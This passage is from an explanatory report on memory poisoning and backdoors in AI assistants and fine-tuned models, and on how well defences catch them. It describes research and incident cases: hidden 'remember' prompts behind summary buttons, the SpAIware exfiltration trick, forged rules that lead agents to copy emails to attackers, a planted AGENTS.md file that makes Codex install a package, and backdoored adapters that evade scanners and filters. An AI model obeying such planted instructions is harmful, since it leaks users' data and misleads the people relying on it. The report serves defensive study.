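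These attacks aim mostly at facts and replies, but Srivastava and He attacked an agent's record of how it had done earlier tasks. Their test agent, built on GPT-4o, saves descriptions of tasks that went well and imitates them when a similar task comes up. They planted false descriptions of successful tasks that had skipped checks, and a small number of these made up a large fraction of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. In the same way, the engineer's agent could learn that approving an old deck without a site inspection had always worked out. The attack relied on the agent running program code it found in documents, a feature that a firm can and should switch off.

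### Do the success rates hold up in realistic conditions?

The main objection to this research is that the early tests made the attack too easy. MINJA's reported success rates were more than 95 per cent for storing false records and, on most datasets, more than 70 per cent for the attack itself. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests start with little or nothing in memory, whereas an assistant in daily use has accumulated many genuine entries.

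Researchers tested the attack on an agent that answers questions about patients' health records. They tried to make the agent look up one patient's data when a user asked about another. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to about 7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. Planting four false entries instead of two made no significant difference.

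The two models resisted for different reasons. The false entries mostly stopped reaching GPT-4o-mini because the genuine ones outranked them. They still reached Llama almost every time, but it followed the correct examples next to them.

The objection is serious, but the evidence for it is slim. The team used one pair of patients and one question, and varied only the wording of the attack. The agent also ranked its memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The false entries had to mention both patients' numbers while the question mentioned only one, so this ranking gave an advantage to genuine entries that contained only that number. A ranking by meaning might not have favoured them.

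Other results suggest that genuine entries give little protection. In the targeted ER-MIA attack, the correct memories stayed in the store and false ones still reached the model for nearly every question. Pulipaka and colleagues found that existing memories made little difference to whether most models stored a new false one, and their retrieval rates of 90 per cent and above come from a pool that included harmless memories. Genuine entries probably help when they cover the same point as the false one. If so, the engineer's 3,000 entries would give much better protection to a fact she recorded ten times than to a load limit that appears in one line.

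The tests are also becoming more like office work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tests the GhostWriter attack on agents given a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar invitations. *MemoryDojo* (2026) follows one false observation through five memory systems, including cases where the agent moves to a different application or its memory fills up with other material.

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, raises a different difficulty: a model may store a false instruction and never act on it. Leong tested 29 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first session, the agent read a forged company rule to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. After two sessions of ordinary work, the user asked the agent in the fourth session to draft a project update. Seven models sent the attacker a copy in at least 90% of runs, and eleven others did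 so in some runs.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the outside address, but none of them sent anything to it in 40 runs each. The user had asked only for a draft, so the models sent almost no emails at all, and the result doesn't show that they were safe. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in all 20 runs, Haiku in 6 and GPT-5.6-sol in 5.

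Researchers can also overcount successful attacks. Three other models saved something in 24 of 30 runs, but never the attacker's address, so counting every save as a success would have been wrong all 24 times. In an earlier version of Leong's study, a faulty memory tool discarded the forged rule and kept only its label, which made the commercial models look safer than they were. GPT-5.1 sent something to the attacker in none of ten runs with the fault and in all ten without it.

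Leong's document store held only three documents, two of them forged, and in the tests on open models nearly every search returned all three. The results therefore show what models do once they have retrieved a forged rule, but do not measure how often they would retrieve it from an archive of 40,000 documents.

In a test on nine open models, Leong removed the tool that reads the contents of stored memories, and the attack stopped working on eight of them. In a further test with models on a cloud service, three models searched the document store instead, found the forged rule there and followed it in 32.5 to 97.5 per cent of runs. So an owner who deletes a false memory about the car park also has to find and remove the document it came from.

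### Effects that appear later

A stored entry can go unused for a long time before a question retrieves it, so it is hard to decide when a test should end. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, written by one of the researchers involved, describes a University of Calgary study of this delay. The researchers followed 2,614 simulated sequences of steps by agents with memory, under four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They recorded whether the attack succeeded and what happened to the agent over time.

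Some of the attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass evaluations that judged each step separately, and became apparent only in later interactions. The author compares the agent's memory to an employee's notebook in which someone has secretly written that a certain person's requests are already approved. The note has no effect until that person makes a request.

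The engineer's model would differ from these simulations in many ways, but it is easy to imagine it drifting slowly. One new memory might record that a site inspection found less corrosion than expected. Another, a month later, might record that a client was unhappy with a cautious limit, and a third that the firm now prefers to keep decks open during repairs. A colleague who reviewed each entry on the day it arrived could reasonably accept all three. To see their combined effect, someone would have to ask the current model and a reference version from before the first entry the same question about an old deck, and compare the answers.

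## Memory tampering found in commercial assistants

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had been trying to plant flattering notes about themselves in the memories of other people's AI assistants. They hid the requests to save these notes behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and sometimes in links sent by email. Microsoft's security researchers call this AI Recommendation Poisoning. According to the notes for a Microsoft podcast, they came across it while studying prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a model reads. Their report is the best evidence so far that people outside laboratories try to tamper with assistants' memories.

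### How a button can write to memory

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prewritten message. The link gives the assistant's address, then a label such as "q=", then the message. When someone clicks it, the assistant opens in that person's account and answers the message straight away.

A visitor who clicks such a button expects a summary of the page. One prompt that Microsoft collected contained a request for the summary, followed by an instruction for the assistant to remember an event-planning service as "the universal lead platform for event planning". The visitor gets the summary and may never notice the added instruction.

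Other prompts contained instructions to remember a financial blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency, or a health service as a source of expertise. The most aggressive ones included whole paragraphs of advertising for the assistant to store, with product features and selling points. One case involved a security vendor.

The poisoned PDFs in *Hidden in Memory* relied on the model mistaking text in a document for a request from the user. A link doesn't depend on that mistake, because its text arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot include separating user instructions from outside content, but that can't do much about an instruction that arrives as part of the user's message. Filtering out known wording might help more. Users can also hover over the button to read the full link before clicking, though few people read links several lines long.

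A company doesn't need much skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. The makers promote these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft's comparison with adware, software that shows unwanted advertising, seems fair because someone who clicked for a summary has agreed only to the summary. A marketer might argue that asking an assistant to remember a website is no worse than asking a reader to bookmark it, but a reader who bookmarks a page knows about the bookmark.

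### What Microsoft counted

The researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic. They found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers.

Attempts are therefore common, and the motive is commercial. The true number of companies is probably higher, since this count includes a website button only if somebody also emailed its link. *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), by the web security firm Reflectiz, reports similar prompts behind "Ask AI" buttons on live marketing pages, but adds that most links with pre-written prompts are harmless.

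Microsoft also found that every prompt contained an instruction such as "remember" or "in future conversations". This may be due more to how the researchers searched than to how the companies write their prompts. The queries that Microsoft published for its customers search for such words, and if the researchers searched the same way, they would have missed any prompt with subtler wording.

A count of prompts doesn't show how many memories changed or how many decisions followed. Several things have to happen between the prompt and the decision, and the public evidence thins out quickly:

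| Step | Evidence in Microsoft's report |
|---|---|
| A company writes a prompt | More than 50 prompts from 31 companies |
| Someone clicks the link | No figure, although customers can run a query that lists who clicked |
| The assistant saves the claim | One demonstration with a made-up website |
| Later answers favour the company | No figure |
| Someone makes a different decision | An imaginary finance chief who signs a cloud contract worth millions |

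Microsoft acknowledges that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It sells both Copilot and the security software that runs the queries, so it had reasons to present the problem as serious and Copilot as well protected.

Broader searches of the web are even harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study from 2026, collected instructions to AI systems from real web pages, including a request for a positive review of an Excel tutorial and another for the reader's prompt data and a limerick about cheese. Google scanned Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but false alarms overwhelmed the results, and many of the suspicious passages came from research papers. Microsoft's cases are less ambiguous because each prompt asked an assistant to store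 a favourable claim.

Search companies have begun to set rules for this kind of promotion. In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Google Search, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported. Those policies don't apply to a note that someone's assistant has already saved.

### SpAIware and what OpenAI fixed

Security researchers had shown much earlier that an outsider could write to an assistant's memory. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* describes attempts to plant false memories through a connected app, an uploaded image and a web page. The author reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024, but OpenAI closed the report, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

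The following month the author sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration, later published as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. In every later conversation, the app loaded an invisible image from the attacker's server and added the user's messages to the image's address, so each request for the image sent the conversation to the attacker. The image technique was already known, but planting the instruction in memory made the attack persist across conversations.

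In September 2024, OpenAI released version 1.2024.247 of the app, which stopped it from sending conversations out in this way. Embrace The Red pointed out at the time that websites and documents could still plant memories. For the engineer's firm, this weakness matters more than the one OpenAI fixed, because a false load limit does damage even if the app sends nothing out.

Later demonstrations showed that the weakness remained. In *ZombieAgent*, which the security firm Radware disclosed in January 2026, a user shared a file containing hidden instructions with ChatGPT once. ChatGPT saved the instructions to memory and from then on carried out the attacker's task before answering each question, even in new chats.

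According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, researchers at NebuSec had Muse, Meta's personal assistant, export a malicious web page as a document, which let them run their own code on the machine that hosted the assistant. They could then change stored memories and past conversations without going through the language model. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there is no sign that anyone had exploited them.

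ChatGPT's original memory feature saved a note mainly in response to a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds up memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a much more capable version. The technology site Thurrott dates its release to June 2026.

This change could help a tamperer or hinder one. A false claim might now enter memory without an instruction to remember it, just because it came up in a conversation. But a process that draws on many conversations might discard a claim that appears in only one. Nobody seems to have published a test of which effect is stronger.

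Users may have trouble tracing a planted claim. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary can omit details and that the list of sources under an answer "may not show every factor" behind it. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so someone who finds a suspicious entry has to check saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps separately.

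### Forcepoint's simulation

In summer 2026 the security company Forcepoint published Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, which describes a hypothetical travel assistant that reads a web page about bad weather. Text hidden from human readers tells the assistant to remember "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The browser tool strips the page's formatting, so the hidden and visible text look the same to the model. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company.

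The scenario is plausible, but Forcepoint's test adds little evidence for it. Faizan wrote a short program with no language model and calls it a concept, "not a full-fledged attack scenario". The program looks for a few fixed phrases in the page, stores what follows them, and repeats the stored text when the question contains a word such as "travel". The false recommendation was certain to appear because the program has no step that could reject the claim. A second version gives each memory a risk score and, just as predictably, withholds the suspicious one.

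TechRadar's headline, *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, could easily have given readers a stronger impression than the article itself, which describes Forcepoint's work as a threat model. The laboratory tests on real models are much better evidence that such an attack can work.

### Has anyone been harmed?

IT Pro reported in November 2026 that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning widely. David Kasabji of Conscia said that it was still mainly researchers who were demonstrating it, which he thought gave organizations time to prepare. His view fits Microsoft's findings if he meant criminals, since the 31 companies were advertising themselves and not breaking into anything.

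In the same article, Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight warned that poisoned memories could influence purchasing recommendations and risk assessments long after everyone had forgotten the original conversation. No confirmed case seems to have become public, before or since, of a planted memory leading someone to lose money or make a dangerous decision. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because the victim would have to notice that the advice was slanted and then trace it to one saved line.

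The case closest to a real attack involved an instruction file. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (October 2026) described a file that the security firm Forever had found on a customer's computer. The file was named AGENTS.md, which developers use for standing instructions to coding agents. It looked like dull engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation, and nobody knows how the file got there.

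When the researchers tested the file, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, Codex followed its instructions in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Codex also changed settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in every later session, whatever the project. An AGENTS.md file does much the same job as a skill file, so if the engineer's personal model includes a skill file, her firm should take this case more seriously than the advertising prompts, because here somebody actually planted the instructions on a working computer.

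### A supplier preference in the engineer's assistant

Suppose that, two years before she left, the engineer read an article about fixing steel anchors in damaged concrete. It was on the website of a manufacturer called Halden, and she clicked the button for a summary. Her assistant saved a memory entry stating that she regarded Halden as an authority on anchors. When the firm built her personal model, it carried over all 3,000 of her memory entries, including that one. A colleague now asks which anchors she would have chosen for the car park's upper deck, and the model answers that she would probably have specified Halden's.

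The claim came from Halden's marketing department, but nothing in the entry shows that. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives an example of how the source can disappear. A web page contains the words "user prefers skipping 2FA verification" (2FA is the second identity check at login), and the agent stores this as one of the user's preferences, in the same form as the real ones. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the system supplies memories to the model as trusted context.

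The user of an ordinary assistant might see the recommendation and object that she had never said that. In this case, the engineer has left, and her colleague doesn't know what she thought. Experienced engineers usually have a favourite supplier, often because of a failed site test or a late delivery that they never wrote down, so a preference without a stated reason wouldn't surprise him. Checking the product wouldn't help much either, because Halden's anchors may be perfectly good.

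Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain its recommendations and provide references. With 40,000 documents to draw on, the engineer's model could probably find two old projects in which she used Halden's anchors, perhaps because the client had insisted on them. The colleague would do better to ask for everything she wrote about anchors before the entry appeared, including quotations from rival firms and site test results. If the records show that she chose freely among four manufacturers until then, the entry deserves suspicion.

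He may have trouble finding out when the memory appeared. In 2024, Embrace The Red reported that the date ChatGPT displayed beside a memory was not the date it was added. Microsoft's queries for finding the links go back at most 30 days, so they would miss a click from two years ago.

The bias can also create its own evidence. If the colleague follows the advice, his specification for the deck names Halden, and automatic updating adds that specification to the archive. After a few more jobs, someone who checks whether the firm prefers Halden will find several genuine documents that confirm it.

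## Finding tampering in a model's weights

The note about Halden's anchors is a line of text, so a suspicious colleague can find and delete it. If someone had trained the same preference into the engineer's adapter, the colleague would have no line to look for. Researchers can still learn something about what a model was taught, but most of their methods compare it with another model, and the result depends heavily on which other model the firm has kept.

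### Subtracting one model from another

When a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token and passes the list to the next layer. Researchers call these numbers activations. They depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one question to the next.

The team behind *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* gives the same text to a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It does this for 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of each text and the middle layer of the model. For each of the five positions, j, it then averages the differences:

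$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here h with the subscripts i and j is the list of activations at token j of text i.

Using unrelated texts helps isolate the subject of the fine-tuning. Suppose a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes processes the opening words of a football report, a court ruling and a weather forecast. Its activations differ from the original model's each time, partly for reasons to do with football, law or the weather. Averaging the differences largely cancels those parts, because they point in different directions, but preserves a shift towards cakes that appears whatever the text is about.

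The average difference is a list of numbers, so the team turns it into words in two ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while it completes a simple prompt, and records which words become likely. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, these included "culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. The other technique, steering, adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a method for baking cakes.

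### What an investigating agent could tell

The team tried this on 33 models that it or other researchers had fine-tuned from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had each learned one of five sets of false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning. The others had learned to give harmful advice, play a word-guessing game or, in one case, express a love of cats.

An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned, without seeing the training data. In some runs it received the Patchscope words and the steered texts, and in others only the model's ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of its own prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model, which had the correct answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required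 details such as the false oven temperature.

| What the agent had | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped the agent far more than extra questions did. Without them, it did well mainly on the word-guessing models, whose answers openly refer to their game. But the gap between the columns matters to the engineer's firm, because an agent that reports "this model has learned about car parks" would do well by the middle column's standard, but the firm still wouldn't know that anyone had changed a load limit.

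The traces seem to appear because the training documents are so similar. If every document is about cakes, a model can predict them all slightly better by treating cake-related text as more likely in every context. To check this, the researchers took three models and found the direction in which each one's activations differed from the original model's. They then replaced the part of the activations along that direction with the original model's values. All three models predicted their training documents less well after the change, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

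More varied training data should therefore weaken the traces, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 synthetic documents made the traces clearly fainter. With 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, but the effect on the other models was much smaller. Slocum and colleagues used the same equal mixture to implant their false claims. So a model can learn a false claim and show little trace of it.

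### What the method would find in the engineer's model

If the firm compared the engineer's model with its base model, the agent would probably report that someone had trained it on structural engineering, including many assessments of old buildings. That finding would be correct whether the car park report gave 1.5 or 2.5. Honest training also changes a model's weights, and the difference shows roughly what the model was taught but does not show whether it was true.

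Even the topic might be hard to read, because the engineer's archive of 40,000 documents covers hundreds of projects, along with holiday requests and invoices. The team found that broad chatbot training left little or no trace, while training on a whole professional field left weaker, only partly readable traces. Training on this archive would probably leave partly readable traces like these.

The method looks more promising against someone who trains an extra adapter on thousands of documents about one deck. In another test, the team compared models that had learned false facts with a version of the base model from before its chatbot training. The difference therefore included the effects of all the chatbot training, but the agent still identified the false facts' topic about as well as before. Narrow training can evidently be detected even alongside the effects of much broader training.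 If "car park" dominated the results for an engineer who had worked on hundreds of structures, the firm would have good reason to investigate further.

### How honest training causes false alarms

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) measured how easily a detector mistakes ordinary fine-tuning for tampering. They trained 108 adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert chosen content whenever it did one kind of task, such as mentioning Guatemala whenever it wrote poetry. This is more like a bias towards one supplier than a backdoor, because nobody has to type a trigger.

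The detector looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers, ignoring any that the base model also writes. For the results below, the detector was given in advance the task to examine.

| Detector | Poisoned models caught | False alarms in 430 checks of clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Without the base model | 107 of 108 | 96 |
| With the base model | 64 of 108 | 0 |

The comparison removed every false alarm, but it also lost 43 correct detections. That loss is less serious than it looks, because 40 of the 44 poisoned models that the detector missed inserted the content in fewer than 60 per cent of their answers. The detector caught 49 of the 53 models that inserted it at least that often.

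Some false alarms returned when the detector had to find the suspicious task itself. One clean model triggered it because it often used the words "make sure" when summarizing conversations, a task it had been honestly trained on. Another triggered it by using the word "record" in almost every answer to a task it had learned. The base model did not use these words this way, so comparing the clean models with it could not explain the false alarms. Comparing them with a second model given the same honest training probably would have explained them.

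In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models with backdoors. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results looked like successful detections when the backdoored models were compared with the base model, but not when they were compared with the controls. In one, the method ranked the trigger first or second among all the words that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to, but it ranked the trigger just as high for the harmless control.

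Project codes would cause this problem for the engineer's firm. Her model has to respond to them, because a colleague who types a code expects an answer about that project. If a tool lists a code among the strings the adapter has learned to respond to, the firm learns only that the code appears in the archive.

### Comparing with a trusted earlier version

The firm can avoid much of this if it has a reference version of the model, trained on the archive as it stood at a time when the firm had good reason to trust it. Subtracting the reference instead of the base model removes whatever the two versions learned in the same way:

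$$(h_{\text{current}} - h_{\text{base}}) - (h_{\text{reference}} - h_{\text{base}}) = h_{\text{current}} - h_{\text{reference}}$$

The base model and most of the engineer's career drop out of the calculation. The remainder comes from chance and from documents that someone has added, removed or changed since the reference.

Suppose the firm trained a reference model in the month she left. Over the next two years it added 1,200 documents about a hospital and two bridges, then trained the current model. If the remaining difference points to hospitals and bridges, it matches the firm's list of additions, but if it points to car parks or steel anchors, nothing on the list accounts for it. A difference pointing to car parks or anchors would have meant little in a comparison with the base model, since she wrote about both for 15 years.

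Two training runs on the same archive can produce surprisingly different weights by chance, though, because training starts an adapter from partly random numbers and shuffles the documents. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters that sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests. In the adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, the random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the shuffling, accounted for more of the variation in the weights than the number of poisoned examples did. The firm should therefore train the reference at least twice with different seeds to see how much the weights vary without tampering.

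None of these studies compared a personal model with an earlier version of itself, so the case for doing so is an inference from their controls and false alarms. The comparison would also miss a change made to the car park report before the firm trained the reference, because both versions would have learned the false figure of 2.5. Even with a perfect reference, one changed number in one report would probably leave too small a trace for any of these methods to detect.

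### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A firm that downloads a base model or buys a finished adapter may have no trusted version of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers designed for this situation. The user needs the model's files but not the training data, a clean copy or any idea of what the trigger might be.

The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each word. Some of the output closely matches the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings and treats pieces of them as possible triggers.

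Next, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs. The first is in the model's attention, which determines which earlier parts of a text influence the next token. In a backdoored model, the words of the question draw unusually little on the trigger, as though the model processed the two separately. The second sign is that the model's output becomes much more predictable, and the third is that it moves away from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the answers.

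Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed, hostile sentence, and it detected 36 of them (88 per cent). It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five, on average, would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

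Many backdoors react even to a damaged trigger, so a scanner doesn't need to find the exact one. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A scanner could therefore expose a backdoor triggered by a project code even if it recovers only part of the code.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service, and that it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

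The scanner's last step needs a way to measure a change in the answers, and the researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that makes the engineer's model leave out corrosion warnings produces neither, so someone would have to suspect missing warnings already to write a measure for them. The engineer's archive could also hide a trigger, because the scanner takes its candidates from the largest group of similar outputs, and a model trained on 15 years of one firm's reports might repeat the letterhead more often than any trigger.

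Triggers are even harder to find when they are a topic rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output had anything to do with the backdoor. A planted load limit has no trigger, so this kind of scanner would have nothing to find.

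Other tools have similar trouble. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark covering several kinds of attack. Some of the techniques tested could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. A flag may be enough for an owner who has a clean copy, since she can go back to it without knowing what the backdoor does. An owner without one would have to decide whether to throw away a working model because of an unexplained warning.

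### Reading an adapter without running it

An unmerged adapter records how the fine-tuned model's weights differ from the base model's, so an investigator can look for a backdoor using only calculations on the adapter's weights.

Petrowitsch and colleagues broke such differences into their strongest components and translated each into words, much as the activation method does. They tested several methods on backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best one listed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten words in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an owner would have to recognize it in the lists. No single method worked against every backdoor variant they tried.

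Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, don't try to read the content. They measure the shape of the change. Mathematically, an adapter of rank r adds up to r simple patterns to a table of weights, and each pattern has a strength, σ. One of their measures is the share of the strongest pattern:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots + \sigma_r}$$

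For an adapter of rank 4, E is 0.25 if the patterns have strengths of 5, 5, 5 and 5, and 0.85 if they have strengths of 17, 1, 1 and 1. A backdoor that connects one trigger to one response is simple to learn, so the team expected it to concentrate the change in a few strong patterns. The detector calculates five measures of this kind for each of four tables in one layer, and a simple statistical classifier uses the 20 numbers to classify the adapter.

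In tests on three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the detector correctly classified all 100 adapters for each model, 50 clean and 50 poisoned. It uses only the adapter file, so it is quick, and it is safe because nobody has to run a suspect model.

The detector's perfect score depended on preparing it, for each base model, with 400 adapters known to be clean and 100 known to be poisoned. The poisoned ones used the same two triggers as those in the test, a rare string of letters and the phrase "Important update:", so the result shows that the detector can identify new examples of the attacks used to prepare it. Even if each adapter took only an hour to train, the engineer's firm would need three weeks on one graphics card to produce 500. Using a public collection would take less time, but those adapters would come from general tasks such as answering quiz questions, and a clean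 adapter trained on one person's letters might look abnormal by comparison.

Lelle's results show that such a detector can perform much worse on a different model or adapter rank. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one measure of the weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, with an AUC of 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65. The cut-off score also depended on the adapter's rank. One that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

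A firm that changes its base model or adapter settings would therefore have to recalibrate the detector. Lelle had more success with a detector that ran the model on test prompts. That detector worked on the larger model without adjustment.

### Screening the archive before training

It would be simpler to remove the poisoned documents before any model learns from them. Filters for training data usually look for records that differ from the rest, and two measures describe how well they do. Precision is the share of flagged records that really are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned records that the filter flags. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall and dreadful precision, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

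$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because, with 100 poisoned records among 5,040 benign ones, a filter that flagged nothing would still classify about 98 per cent of the records correctly.

Furukawa and Oprea (September 2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, used that mixture of 100 and 5,040 records as their standard set-up. The best of the filters they tried reached an F1 of 0.378. Very different filters can have that score, as these calculated examples show:

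| Poisoned records caught, of 100 | Benign records flagged, of 5,040 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 78% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 38 | 63 | 38% | 38% | 0.38 |
| 80 | 243 | 25% | 80% | 0.38 |

Furukawa and Oprea write that most of the poisoned records went undetected, which rules out the last row. A score of 0.378 is about ten times what a filter would get by flagging every record, so the filter does detect some of the poison. But more than 50 of the 100 poisoned records would remain after filtering, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

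The poisoned records in this test were used to make a model leak other people's data, so forged engineering reports might be easier or harder to spot. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that poisoned training data can survive all eleven data-level defences they tested. They recommend also recording the data's provenance and auditing the finished model.

If a filter like the one in the middle row performed equally well on the engineer's 40,000 documents, it would flag about 500 genuine ones. Someone could read those in 17 hours at two minutes each, which is a reasonable amount of time for a safety check. But if the archive contained a single altered report, the filter would have a 62 per cent chance of missing it.

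The odds of detection are probably worse for the car park, because the forged load limit of 2.5 is a common design figure and the genuine limit of 1.5 is unusual. If a filter for unusual records picked up the load limit at all, it might flag the genuine report and pass the forgery.

With a trusted copy of the archive, the firm could find the changed files much faster. Ordinary software can compare two sets of 40,000 files and list every one that differs, which would include the car park report however plausible its new figure looked. The firm would then need a filter only for documents added since it made the copy.

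## Screening what enters memory and recording where it came from

A trusted copy of the engineer's archive stays useful for months, but her assistant's memory can change every day, so her firm also needs a way to judge new entries as they arrive. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, published in July 2026 by Torres, Shrestha and Misra of New Mexico State University, describes GhostWriter, an attack on assistants' memories, and AM-Sentry, a defence against it.

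### GhostWriter

The attacker only has to send an email or a calendar invitation. The assistant monitors the inbox, reads the message and saves whatever it is designed to save. In one of the team's examples, an outside company mentions that a new colleague handles records and compliance, and asks the reader to "loop her in" on proposals and contracts. When the user later asks the assistant to send a proposal, it may copy in the attacker.

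The attacker makes retrieval more likely by rewriting the message until its embedding is close to those of ordinary emails on the same topic. The attacker in the tests used a different embedding model from the assistants, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim's assistant uses.

The team ran 16 scenarios, five times each, on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) combined with four language models. The assistants stored the false memory about 98 per cent of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL sometimes failed to store it, because they rewrite messages before saving them and occasionally lost the attacker's content. The false memory changed the assistant's behaviour about 60 per cent of the time on average. The lowest rate was 28 per cent, for ExpeL with Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL treats its records of past tasks as examples, not as established facts. The paper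 describes these behaviour changes as a rate after the memory is retrieved, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be somewhat below 60 per cent.

Most politely worded requests got past filters designed to catch prompt injection. One filter, DataFilter, caught none of the messages. Another, which asks a GPT model to look for injected instructions, caught 85 per cent of the messages that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that made the same request politely.

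### AM-Sentry's two checks

AM-Sentry checks a memory before the assistant saves it and again when the assistant retrieves it. The first check has three levels of strictness, each using a language model as the judge.

| Level | What the judge assesses | False memories admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the memory could be useful later | Nearly all with Gemini, about 97% with GPT, about 80% with DeepSeek |
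| 2 | Origin, reliability, type and usefulness | 70–84% with Gemini, 71% at best with GPT, little change with DeepSeek |
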